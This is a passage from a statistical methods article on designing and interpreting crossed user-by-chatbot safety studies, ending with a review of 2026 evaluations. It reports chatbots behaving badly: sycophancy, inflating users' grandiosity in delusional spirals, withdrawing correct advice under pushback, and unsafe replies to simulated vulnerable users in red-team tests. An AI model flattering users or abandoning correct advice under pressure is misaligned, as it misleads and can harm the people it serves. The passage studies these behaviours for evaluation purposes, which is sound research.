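Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this ceiling on real benchmarks. In the main study, nine language models scored replies from 42 systems three times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. The benchmark questions correspond to users here, since every system answers the same ones. On questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of open-ended prompts, the ceiling for a single judge was 0.60. Reaching 0.80 with 30 questions would take 25 judges.

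The ceiling depends heavily on which judges count as acceptable. Anand included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge. Without these three, the MT-Bench ceiling rose to 0.798 and five judges were enough for 0.80. On the other three sets of questions, a single judge could then exceed 0.80. The algebra implies that a ceiling exists, but these results do not support a general claim that one judge is never enough.

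Better scoring instructions can help more than extra judges. In a comparison using the same systems, questions and judges, Anand replaced the generic instructions with MT-Bench's own, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for some questions. The number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. Extra questions raise the coefficient very little near its ceiling. With MT-Bench's own instructions, a coefficient of 0.75 takes either two judges and 30 questions or one judge and 77 questions, and a single judge cannot reach 0.80 with any number of questions.

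In a smaller test with 11 systems, asking judges which of two replies was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, almost removing it. But a system's reply won 8.6 percentage points more often in first position than in second, so each comparison has to run in both orders.

Anand's 42 systems were 14 language models with three prompt configurations each. When Anand ranked the 14 models instead of the 42 systems, the MT-Bench ceiling with all nine judges fell from 0.60 to 0.40. Counting versions of one chatbot as separate models can therefore make a study look larger and more reliable.

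### Finding particular bad pairings

An operator may want to know which users do badly with which chatbots. This takes far more repeats than ranking models, because each interaction effect belongs to a single cell and no other cell helps to average out its chance variation. The coefficient for a cell's interaction is:

σ²_um / (σ²_um + σ²_e/r)

The estimated interaction effect for a user-model pairing has a reliability of 0.17 with one conversation per pairing, 0.50 with five and 0.80 with 20. At 0.50, many of the ten pairings with the worst estimates would be there by chance.

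Running 20 repeats in all 240 cells would take 4,800 conversations, but a two-stage design reduces this to 1,600. The researcher first runs five repeats in every cell, then runs 20 new conversations in each of the 20 cells with the worst shrunken values. The final estimates for those 20 cells should use only the new conversations, to avoid bias from regression to the mean.

### Ways to spend 1,200 conversations

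With eight models, a budget of 1,200 conversations allows 150 per model. Those 150 can come from a few users who talk to each model often or from many users who talk to each model once. The table gives the standard errors to expect if the true components match those in the running example.

| Users × repeats | Conversations per user | Interaction component | User component | Difference between two models |
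|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 10 | 80 | 4.3 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| 30 × 5 | 40 | 4.1 | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| 50 × 3 | 24 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 75 × 2 | 16 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 150 × 1 | 8 | cannot be computed | 5.3 | 1.3 |

More users and fewer repeats are always better for comparing models or estimating the user component. Anand similarly found that, for judged benchmarks, a single run was best at every budget examined, with the money spent on more questions and more judges instead. In the main study, Anand still ran everything three times to separate chance from the interactions.

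In this example, about five repeats give the most precise estimate of the interaction, and three are nearly as good. Fifty users with three repeats is probably the best plan overall, since it loses little precision on the interaction and gains some on everything else. Repeats would matter more if the interaction were weaker. With an interaction component of 5 instead of 20, the standard error would be 2.6 with five repeats and 4.5 with two.

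At the pace of Seshadri and colleagues' study, 40 conversations would take about six hours, too long for one sitting, and 16 would take about two and a half. If the interaction is the main target, two full rounds with fewer people are much better than having each person talk to all eight models once and repeat a single pairing. The single-repeat design fits 133 people into the budget and makes it possible to estimate the residual, but the standard error of the interaction component would be about 13, too large to distinguish a component of 20 from zero.

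### Why power can level off

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant effect when the effect is real. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) showed that adding participants typically can't bring power close to 100%, contrary to what many researchers assume, when participants respond to a sample of stimuli, such as words or faces, and the conclusion is meant to apply to other stimuli too. As participants increase, power levels off at a maximum that depends on the stimuli and can be low.

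Chatbots can take the place of the stimuli. A researcher might ask whether open-weight chatbots, whose weights anyone can download, are riskier than closed ones. Suppose the true difference is 10 points, the variance among models of the same kind is 50, and the study has four models of each kind. Power is about 38% with 30 users and 5 repeats, and unlimited users and repeats would raise it only to 39%, because the four open-weight models may happen to be unusually safe or risky for their kind. With 16 models of each kind, 18 users and 2 repeats, power rises to about 96%, and the study needs 1,152 conversations instead of 1,200.

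The same limit applies to users when a researcher compares two particular chatbots. If the chatbots' true averages are 5 points apart, a study with four users has about 20% power to detect the difference, even with unlimited repeats. With 30 users and 5 repeats, the power is about 84%.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives some rules of thumb for crossed designs. Enlarging the sample whose effects vary more generally helps more. If both vary about equally, enlarging the smaller sample helps more. For example, adding 10 to a sample of 10 usually helps more than adding 10 to a sample of 300. The paper cites a meta-analysis in one field of psychology whose studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to respond to. Chatbot studies can easily have the same imbalance, since another user is usually easier to find than another independent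 model.

If people can manage only a few conversations, Judd and colleagues suggest giving different groups of participants different sets of stimuli. Three groups could each talk to a different set of six chatbots, three open-weight and three closed, so the study would cover 18 models while each person talked to only six. Open-weight and closed models can still be compared directly within each group, although individual models from different sets are hard to compare.

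### Planning by simulation

Formulas like those above need balanced data and a simple question, and they can overestimate power. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, compared the formulas with simulation, using a reading experiment that measured a 16-millisecond difference in reaction time as 1,020 people responded to 420 words. Simulated studies with samples of these people and words had lower power than the formulas predicted. With 40 people and 40 words, average power was only 41%.

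Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, explain how to plan a study by simulation. The researcher creates many artificial datasets, analyses each one, and counts how often the result is significant. For a user-by-model study, the procedure could look like this:

1. Choose the result that matters and the smallest size that would change a decision. This might be a difference of 5 points between two chatbots, or an interaction component large enough to make routing users worthwhile.
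2. Write down a low, a middle and a high value for each variance component, using earlier studies or a pilot.
3. Draw a random effect for every user, model, cell and conversation, and add them up to make one artificial dataset. Include the real study's complications, such as a scale that ends at 3, missing conversations and incomplete pairings.
4. Analyse this dataset with exactly the formula planned for the real data.
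5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. For a test, record how often it is significant. For a component, record how far the estimates spread around the true value.
6. Change the numbers of users, models and repeats, and choose the cheapest design that still works with the pessimistic values.

With 1,000 datasets, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough, because the guesses in step 2 usually add much more error.

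A small pilot helps with the guess for the residual but much less with the guess for the interaction. Ten users, four models and two repeats make 80 conversations. If the true components match the running example, the pilot would narrow the residual of 100 to between about 67 and 164, but the standard error for the interaction would be about 22, which is larger than the component itself. It is safer to try a range of values than to plan around the pilot's estimate.

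Published effects tend to be too large, because studies that happen to find large effects are more likely to be published. Kumle and colleagues therefore recommend planning for the smallest effect of interest, and in one example they reduce the earlier effects by 15%. They also warn against taking the planning values from the experiment whose power is being calculated, and against calculating power after the results are in.

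The software that runs the conversations also needs checking before the pilot. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges initially returned a stored copy of the first answer for 99.8% of the repeats, so the judges looked perfectly consistent and the residual was zero. Caching the chatbot's replies would cause the same problem in a user-by-model study, and a decision study based on such a pilot would lead to far too few conversations.

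### When only a few models exist

Thirty independent chatbots may not exist, or may cost too much to test. A company that treats three products as fixed can leave out the model component and still estimate the others, but the results would apply only to those three chatbots. Like the original plan, a study of 3 models, 100 users and 4 repeats takes 1,200 conversations. It has 99 × 2 = 198 degrees of freedom for the interaction, almost as many as the original plan, and the standard error of the interaction component would be about 4.7.

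If a study includes every chatbot available in a market, those models are the whole population, and the variance among them is known about as precisely as their averages. The interval of 21 to 211 matters only for generalizing to other chatbots, such as next year's.

A researcher who does want to generalize can add models as companies release them. Simulated users make this practical if the personas, judges and user simulator version stay the same. Rerunning a few old models alongside each new group would show whether anything else in the setup has changed. Until there are many more models, the researcher should report the model component with its full interval, even if the upper limit is ten times the lower one.

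## What a variance share does and does not show

Even a precisely estimated variance share describes only how scores differ within one set of users and models, on one scale. Readers often mistake it for a fact about chatbots in general, or for a division of blame between the user and the model.

### The range of users and models

In the running example, excluding the residual, users account for 30% of the variance, models for 50% and the interaction for 20%. Suppose the personas had been more alike, so that every user effect and every interaction was half as large. Halving an effect divides its variance by four, so the user component would fall from 30 to 7.5 and the interaction from 20 to 5. The model component would stay at 50, but its share of the smaller total would rise to 80%, even though the eight chatbots had not changed.

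Adding an extreme model also raises the models' share of the variance. A ninth chatbot whose average risk was 40 points above that of the other eight would raise the model component from 50 to about 220 and lower the users' share from 30% to 11%.

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) makes this point about genetics, where the same equation splits differences in height between genes and environment. The split depends on which genes and environments are common in the population. Lewontin also rejects the idea that removing a source of variance would reduce the total by that source's component. In the four-cell example, the model accounted for 27% of a variance of 411, but giving everyone model Y would raise the variance to 576, because users A and B differ most with Y.

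*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) shows how much variance shares can change. In its simulated social network, every member was an AI agent with a persona taken from an account on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and one of five language models wrote each agent's posts. Persona and model belong to the same agent, so this is not a user-by-model design, but the shares raise the same problem. The table gives the percentage of variance in comments per post that each factor explains on its own.

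| Models in the network | Model | Persona | Simulation run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.0% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 5.6% | 4.9% |

Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the choice of model matters more as more models are mixed. But the networks also grew from 20 agents to 40, and the four-model networks left out one of the five models. Differences between runs also shrank, which increases the share of variance due to everything else.

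The models' share still rose, from 6.7% to 31.6%, when agents were compared only within the same run and the predictions were tested on new data. A small part of that rise comes from having more models in each run. A comparison within one run measures each model against the average of the models in that run. With two models, the expected variance around that average is half the variance among models in general, and with four it is three-quarters. Going from two models to four would therefore increase the variance due to the model by half, even if the models differed no more than before. The models' share grew almost fivefold, so they may also have become more influential, but the larger networks and the missing fifth model may have contributed too.

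A simple test for this problem is to repeat the analysis leaving out each model in turn. When Roytburg and Ippolito did this for the two-model networks, the models' share fell to 2.3% without GLM-4 and rose to 25.2% without Magistral. It also helps to report standard deviations in the units of the outcome. In the running example, these are about 5.5 points for users, 7.1 for models and 4.5 for the interaction. In the version with more similar personas, the standard deviation for models would still be 7.1, so a reader could see that only the users had changed.

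### Small shares that matter

Suppose one of the 240 pairings in the running example is dangerous, with a risk score 30 points higher than it would otherwise have been. On average, this adds 30²/240 = 3.75 to the interaction component, which rises from 20 to about 24. Nobody would notice the increase, because it is smaller than the component's standard error of 4.1. The component would rise by the same amount if all 240 interactions were 9% larger and no pairing was especially dangerous.

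Variance shares look even smaller when the outcome is rare. If harm occurs in 1% of conversations with one model and 2% with another, the choice of model explains only about 0.17% of the variance in whether a conversation is harmful. But over a million conversations, using the safer model would result in 10,000 fewer harmful ones.

Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, found the same discrepancy in baseball. Differences in skill between major-league players explain about a third of 1% of the variance in whether a player gets a hit in a single turn at bat. When Abelson asked psychologists at Yale to guess the figure, their median answer was 25%. Skill matters because its effects accumulate. Based on Abelson's figures, skill would explain about 61% of the variance in players' averages over 500 turns at bat. A chatbot's small effect on a single conversation may also accumulate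 if someone talks to it every day.

In a study of British civil servants that Marmot describes in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variance in deaths from lung cancer. Yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Smoking was therefore a very good target for prevention, even though it was a poor predictor of who would die, since most smokers did not die of lung cancer.

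A report should therefore list the worst cells beside the variance shares, with each cell's average, interval and number of conversations. In the running example, the worst of 240 ordinary cells would typically score 15 to 20 points above its expected value, partly by chance. Running new conversations in the worst cells, as in the two-stage design described earlier, would show which are really dangerous.

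A large service can have problems even if only one user-model pairing in 240 is bad. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for harmful queries that also works for pairings. If a fraction F of pairings is below a danger threshold, the probability that at least one of n new pairings exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 239/240 and 500 new pairings, that probability is 88%, provided the new pairings resemble the old ones.

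Some harms are so rare that a study of this size could miss them entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real chatbot use, estimates that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a sample of 1,200 ordinary conversations would have a 40% chance of containing none.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

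Suppose one user gets harmful advice in 5% of conversations with model X and 10% with model Y. For a second user, the rates are 30% and 47.5%. Whether the move from X to Y affects them differently depends on how the researcher measures the change:

| Change from X to Y | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | 5 points | 17.5 points |
| Ratio of rates | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Ratio of odds | 2.11 | 2.11 |

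The second user is worse affected in percentage points, the first is worse affected in relative terms, and a logistic model would show no interaction. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction *removable* if a change of scale can eliminate it. They warn against choosing a scale to remove an interaction if nobody can interpret the result.

Which scale to use often depends on the decision being made. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study in which smoking alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2 and the two together by 43.1. The combined figure would be about 221 if the risks multiplied and 30.9 if they added. The data were consistent with addition, which means that smoking causes about the same number of extra cancers per thousand people with or without asbestos exposure. The researchers wanted to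 know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking, and this result suggested that they did not. An operator who wants to prevent as many harmful conversations as possible should likewise use percentage points, and would move the second user away from Y first.

The choice of scale is harder when the score stands for something that can't be measured directly, such as dependence. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, pointed out that psychologists need to know how a measured probability relates to the mental process behind it before interpreting an interaction. A judge's scores from 0 to 3 have the same problem, because the step from 0 to 1 may differ in size from the step from 2 to 3. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, simulates 1,000 data points with a significant interaction that disappears when the outcome is replaced by its logarithm.

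#### When the order of models reverses

Some interactions remain under any *monotone* rescaling, meaning one that never changes which of two values is higher. Suppose model X is safer than model Y for one user and riskier for another. Rescaling can change the size of these two differences but not their signs. Removing the interaction would require making the differences equal, which is impossible because one is negative and the other positive. The same is true if one user has the higher risk with X and the other has the higher risk with Y.

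Reversals are uncommon but important. Berrington de González and Cox describe a British study in which women of normal weight who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had a higher risk of endometrial cancer than those who had not (relative risk 1.54). Obese women who had used it had a lower risk (0.67). It would not be sensible to give both groups the same advice about that risk, whatever scale is used to measure the effect.

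Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that, in a two-by-two table without ties, any interaction that involves no reversal is removable. For example, replacing the earlier scores of 10, 12, 20 and 60 with their ranks, 0, 1, 2 and 3, makes the gap between the models 1 for both users. The original 38-point contrast still matters to an operator who cares about those risk points, but it is weak evidence that the two users respond to the models in fundamentally different ways.

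The guarantee for reversals applies when the researcher rescales cell averages or rates. Rescaling each conversation's score before averaging can change the order of the averages. If X always scores 50 and Y scores 0 or 90 equally often, Y has the lower average, 45. Squaring each score first gives X an average of 2,500 and Y an average of 4,050.

#### Floors and ceilings

The bottom of a scale can create a false interaction, as the cap of 100 did in the earlier example, by shrinking a gap between the models that would otherwise be the same for every user. If both models score close to zero, which one looks safer is largely due to chance, so an apparent reversal is weak evidence of an interaction.

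The researcher can check whether the largest interactions are in cells near the ends of the scale, and whether the conclusions hold on other reasonable scales. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a study of survey scales, recommends routinely reporting how results change under monotone transformations. For scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the researcher could repeat the analysis with 0, 1, 4 and 9, which widens the gap between mild and severe failures. Reversals need a separate test, with enough repeats to show that both opposing differences are larger than chance would produce.

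### Variance and responsibility

Suppose half the users are lonely, and all eight models encourage lonely people to keep chatting instead of calling a friend. This raises the risk score by 20 points for lonely users, and nothing else affects the scores. The developers then correct the fault in half the models, and later in all of them. The variance among the cells changes as follows:

| Models corrected | Users | Models | Interaction |
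|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row has the same users, and the fault was always in the models' replies. Yet in the first row, differences between users account for all the variance. An operator who read variance shares as shares of blame might restrict lonely people's access instead of correcting the models.

Lewontin describes the same mistake in genetics. Genes can account for all the variation in a trait in one population, yet a simple change in the environment can still alter the trait completely. Finding out whether models could do better therefore requires changing them. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in long conversations, did this with a prompt that emphasised facts. Sycophancy fell in all eight models, but failures in the opposite direction, such as coldness, became more common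 in each. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, they rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

Variance shares also don't measure how much the user and the model each contributed to a single conversation. Lewontin compares two men who build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks, but we can't do this if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) gives an example with three strains of corn and three fertilisers, in which fertiliser accounts for about 97% of the variation in height. This does not mean that fertiliser produced 97% of any particular plant's height, because the plant could not have grown without seed.

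#### Faults that all models share

Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, argued that when everyone in a population has the same exposure to a cause of disease, comparing sick and healthy people reveals only what makes some people more susceptible, not the cause itself. As Marmot notes, if everyone had smoked the same amount, such a comparison would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Similarly, a chatbot study could identify loneliness as the risk factor and miss an effect that all the chatbots have on lonely people.

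Detecting a fault that models share requires an outside standard. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Comparing the models only with one another would show how they differ around that average, but not that the average is a problem.

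Models can differ greatly in how often they show a fault that they all share. In *FIGS*, the rate of sycophantic failures ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Switching from the worst model to the best would prevent more than half of the failures, but the best model would still fail in about a quarter of conversations.

Whether a shared tendency counts as a fault depends on the outcome. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the option a person already favoured than against it, and its sycophancy was typical of the 54 other language models they tested. Yet talking to it moved people's decisions 0.22 standard deviations away from their initial leanings, apparently because the useful information in its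 replies outweighed the flattery. A judge who scored only the transcripts would have found a problem that did not appear in the average decision.

### Users and models change each other

The equation gives each user a single effect, but users react to what the model writes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. They often rephrased a user's idea, extended it and then praised its importance. If the user later claims to have made a historic discovery, that message partly reflects the chatbot's earlier replies.

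Users also affect how models behave. In conversations that began with the same saved reply, Deng and colleagues found that challenging clients made assistants withdraw correct advice. The score for meeting the user's needs hardly reflected this. With a "confident contrarian" as the user, 70% of the conversations in which the assistant withdrew correct advice still received a passing score, compared with 66% of those in which it kept the advice.

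A crossed design can handle this feedback if the researcher treats each main effect as a total effect. A model's main effect then includes any harm it does by changing how users behave. Adjusting for something that the model has already influenced is a mistake. Suppose Y scores 16 points higher than X, and 10 of those points come from Y making users more distressed. Adjusting for the distress in users' later messages would reduce the gap to about 6 points and make Y look much safer than it is.

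Researchers can detect the feedback by scoring the user's messages separately at each turn. The first message comes before any reply, so its model component should be zero apart from chance. If the same users' later messages differ systematically between models, the models caused those differences. *PRISM-X* measured this turn-by-turn feedback in conversations with people.

### What a report should state

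- **Outcome:** what the judge scored, on what scale, and the results for each outcome separately. In Deng and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna met users' needs in about 60% of conversations but passed the threshold for good advice in only 22%.
- **Users and models:** how the researcher chose them, which versions took part, and how the shares change when the analysis leaves out each model or group of users.
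- **Components:** each one in the units of the outcome, with an interval, and whether the shares include the residual.
- **Repeats:** the number of conversations per cell.
- **Fixed choices:** how the results change with another judge, user simulator or temperature setting. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends reporting this beside the main estimate.
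- **Level:** each model's average, next to an outside standard such as human advice, no chatbot or a fixed safety limit.
- **Worst cells:** their averages and intervals from new conversations.
- **Interactions:** which ones reverse the order of the models, and which of the others survive a change of scale.

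## What crossed studies with simulated users have found

Several studies from 2026 paired the same simulated users with several chatbots. None reported a variance component for the user-by-model interaction, but a study of mental-health risk published enough statistics to calculate one. The interaction accounts for about 11% of the variance in risk scores, compared with about 30% each for users and chatbots. In the other studies, whether users or chatbots mattered more depended heavily on what the researchers scored and what they counted as part of the user.

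### Reinforcing a user's attachment

CoMPASS tested eight models with 20 simulated users, which combined four personas with five sets of instructions. The models' average scores for reinforcing attachment ranged from 0.139 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.987 for Grok 3 Fast, out of a maximum of 3.

Singh and colleagues also divided up the variance in the scores of single replies. The model, the escalation instructions and their interaction together explained 42.8% of the total. Of the remaining variance, 3.1% came from the persona, 18.0% from differences between conversations and 78.9% from differences between replies in the same conversation. The persona therefore accounts for about 1.8% of the total (3.1% of 57.2%).

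The escalation instructions determine what the simulated user writes, so they are part of the user too. The 42.8% therefore combines a model effect, a user effect and a user-by-model interaction, and the results don't show that users hardly matter.

Based on other published figures, the eight model averages have a variance of about 0.087, and the scores of conversations with the same model have an average variance of about 0.093. Differences between models therefore account for about 48% of the variance among the 800 conversation scores. The other 52% comes from the instructions, the personas, the interactions and chance.

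The effect of the simulated user's instructions clearly depends on the model. When the simulated user escalated in all three ways at once (treating the chatbot as a person, bonding with it and depending on it), Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.845 points higher than in the control condition, but Claude Haiku scored only 0.022 points higher.

This interaction changed the size of the gaps between models much more than the models' ranking. Singh and colleagues compared every pair of models across the 20 simulated users. In 17 of the 28 pairs, the corrected p-value was below 0.00001, so the same model must have scored higher with nearly all 20 users. In the four pairs without a significant difference, the two models' average scores were within about 0.02 points of each other.

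The small persona share is weak evidence that personas don't matter, partly because four personas give a very imprecise estimate. The simulator's instructions also left the personas little room to differ. In every condition except the control, the instructions included a deep need to escalate and a direction to continue even when the chatbot pushed back. Before running the study, Singh and colleagues decided to call the persona negligible only if its standard deviation was below 15% of the residual's. It was 19.8%, so they describe the persona as a minor component and do not claim that it has no effect.

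Differences between conversations account for about 10% of the total variance. These differences include any interaction between persona and model, so that interaction accounts for roughly 10% at most.

#### The second judge

The first judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and the second, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in the same order except for one pair of neighbouring models that changed places (a correlation of 0.98). However, the highest model average was 7.1 times the lowest with Claude Sonnet 4 and only 2.4 times with GPT-5.2.

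Much of this change comes from how the judges used the bottom of the scale. The first judge gave a 0 52.4% of the time and the second 8.9%, and the second judge's scores were 0.66 points higher on average. Adding 0.66 to the first judge's highest and lowest averages reduces their ratio from 7.1 to about 2.1 but leaves the gap between them at 0.85 points. The two ratios therefore don't show that the gap in points differed between the judges.

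The two judges disagreed about the effect of escalation. Combined escalation significantly raised the scores of six models according to the first judge and four according to the second. For each type of escalation used alone, the second judge gave the two Claude models lower scores on the matching measure than in the control.

The choice of simulator may still have biased the results. Claude Sonnet 4 simulated all the users, and the two models with the lowest scores are also from Anthropic. A judge from OpenAI produced nearly the same order, so the choice of judge probably does not explain their low scores. But Singh and colleagues did not repeat the study with another simulator, so they could not rule out that Claude models do unusually well with a Claude user.

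### Treating the chatbot as having a mind

Yan and colleagues varied the user simulator as well as the persona. Their personas were a baseline user and 13 variations that each added one characteristic, such as extraversion. The assistants had three social styles (neutral, prosocial and sycophantic), each with or without a memory of facts about the user. Crossing the personas, styles and memory conditions with 100 scenarios gave 8,400 combinations. Every pairing of simulator and assistant ran the same 1,800 randomly chosen combinations, so 13 pairings produced 23,400 conversations.

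The main outcome was the percentage of the user's messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking "What do you think?" This percentage ranged from 17.8% to 52.9% across user simulators, but only from 32.2% to 35.4% across assistants.

Of the 20 possible pairings, Yan and colleagues excluded the four self-pairings and the three with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the user, whose hidden reasoning had counted towards the length limit. The remaining pairings were:

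| User simulator | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol | Simulator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSim-8B | yes | yes | yes | yes | 52.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | yes | yes | yes | 33.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | yes | yes | yes | – | 25.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | yes | yes | – | yes | 17.8% |
| Average of these simulators' rates | 32.0% | 32.3% | 37.1% | 34.6% | |

The gaps make the assistants' averages hard to compare. As an assistant, GPT-6 Luna was never paired with the simulator that had the lowest rate, which was Luna itself. Even if the assistants had no effect, their averages would range from about 32% to 37% (bottom row). If the effects add up, correcting for the gaps could widen the assistants' range from 3 points to about 8 at most, still far less than the 35 points between simulators.

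Message length probably explains part of the difference between simulators, because a longer message has more room for a remark about the assistant's mind. The median message was 56 words for GPT-6 Luna and 183 for OSim-8B, a model trained to simulate human behaviour. The four simulators ranked in the same order on message length and mind attribution.

#### The same persona with different simulators

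Attachment anxiety, a fear of abandonment and a need for closeness, had the largest average effect of the 13 characteristics. It raised mind attribution by 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 simulated the user, but by only 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did. Whether researchers thought it a major risk factor would therefore have depended on which simulator they used. The effects of seven characteristics differed significantly between simulators, and no characteristic had a significant effect with all four simulators.

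These differences are interactions between persona and simulator, which are both parts of the simulated user. They don't show whether anxious users respond differently to different assistants, so they give no reason to match users with assistants.

A simulator may also respond to the wording of a persona instead of its meaning. With OSim-8B, describing someone who lacks close connections raised mind attribution by 17.7 points, but the opposite description also raised it by 11.2 points. Most of the increase from the opposite description disappeared when Yan and colleagues excluded messages that repeated words from the description.

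#### Interactions with the assistant

Yan and colleagues tested some interactions between users and assistants. Making the assistant sycophantic changed users' mind attribution by only 1.0 point on average. The effect was no larger for users with the four characteristics, including attachment anxiety, that the researchers had expected to raise mind attribution.

The effect of memory depended on which model played the user, which is a user-by-model interaction. Giving the assistant facts about the user raised mind attribution by 9.2 points with GPT-6.1 Sol as the user, by 3.8 with GPT-6 Luna, by 1.0 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 0.0 with OSim-8B. Sol and Luna often asked where the assistant got facts they had not mentioned.

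The choice of assistant made much more difference when Yan and colleagues scored the assistants' own messages. Sycophantic instructions raised the share of messages in which Gemini 3.8 Flash presented itself as having a mind by 35.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 to 7.3 points for the other three assistants. The narrow range across assistants in the main outcome therefore applies only to what the simulated users wrote and doesn't show that the assistants themselves were similar.

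Yan and colleagues estimated effects within each pairing, then averaged them, and did not report variance components. Each combination of persona, assistant version and scenario ran only once per pairing, so the most detailed interactions cannot be separated from chance variation.

### Risk to users with mental-health problems

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, a test of how chatbots respond to psychologically vulnerable users. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intents, such as seeking reassurance or permission for a risky action. Simulated users with each of the 30 resulting profiles talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to 10 exchanges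 each.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users and was instructed to stay in character while trying to elicit unsafe replies. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive–compulsive disorder. Among the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score and Grok 4 the highest.

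#### Calculating the components

Weilnhammer and colleagues did not report variance components, but the design is balanced and they published an F value for every effect:

| Effect | Degrees of freedom | F |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 4 | 105.72 |
| Intent | 5 | 26.68 |
| Vulnerability × intent | 20 | 17.42 |
| Chatbot | 8 | 102.4 |
| Vulnerability × chatbot | 32 | 4.65 |
| Intent × chatbot | 40 | 2.31 |
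| Vulnerability × intent × chatbot | 160 | 1.6 |

Each F value is that effect's mean square divided by the residual mean square. If the residual mean square is set to 1, the F values can serve as mean squares. The first three effects all describe the user profile. Multiplying each by its degrees of freedom, adding the results and dividing by 29 gives a mean square of 31.2 for profiles. The same steps for the last three effects give 2.14 for the interaction between profile and chatbot. Treating profiles and chatbots as random, the components are:

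σ²_e = 1

σ²_um = (2.14 − 1)/3 = 0.38

σ²_u = (31.2 − 2.14)/27 = 1.08

σ²_m = (102.4 − 2.14)/90 = 1.11

| | Share of total | Share without residual |
|---|---|---|
| User profiles | 30% | 42% |
| Chatbots | 31% | 43% |
| Interaction | 11% | 15% |
| Residual | 28% | – |

Users and chatbots therefore mattered about equally in this study. But with only nine chatbots, the chatbots' share of the total could plausibly be from about 17% to 63%.

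#### Two kinds of interaction

The interaction between vulnerability and intent has a much larger F value than any interaction involving the chatbot, and it makes up almost 40% of the sum of squares among user profiles. For example, chatbots were fairly safe with users who had obsessive–compulsive disorder, except when those users wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky. This interaction belongs entirely to the user component because it describes which users are at risk averaged over all nine chatbots, so it is not evidence that different users need different chatbots.

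Evidence for that comes from the three interactions that involve the chatbot, all of which were statistically significant. Some chatbots behaved similarly with every profile, whether safely (Claude Sonnet 4.5) or badly (Grok 3 and Grok 4). Others, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the two Gemini models, were much riskier with some profiles than with others.

A rough estimate from the components, assuming the effects follow normal curves, is that a randomly chosen profile would reverse the average order of two randomly chosen chatbots about 17% of the time. Reversals would be rarer between chatbots with very different averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, so hardly any profile could have done better with another chatbot.

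That floor may also account for part of the interaction. Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated their main analysis with a model for ordered scores and reached the same conclusions about the effects they tested, so the limits of the scale probably don't explain everything. But this doesn't show how large the interaction would be on another scale.

#### What the design leaves open

The user share would probably be smaller with a more ordinary range of users, because three psychiatrists wrote the profiles to stress-test chatbots, not to represent chatbot users in general. The profiles don't show whether real people differ this much.

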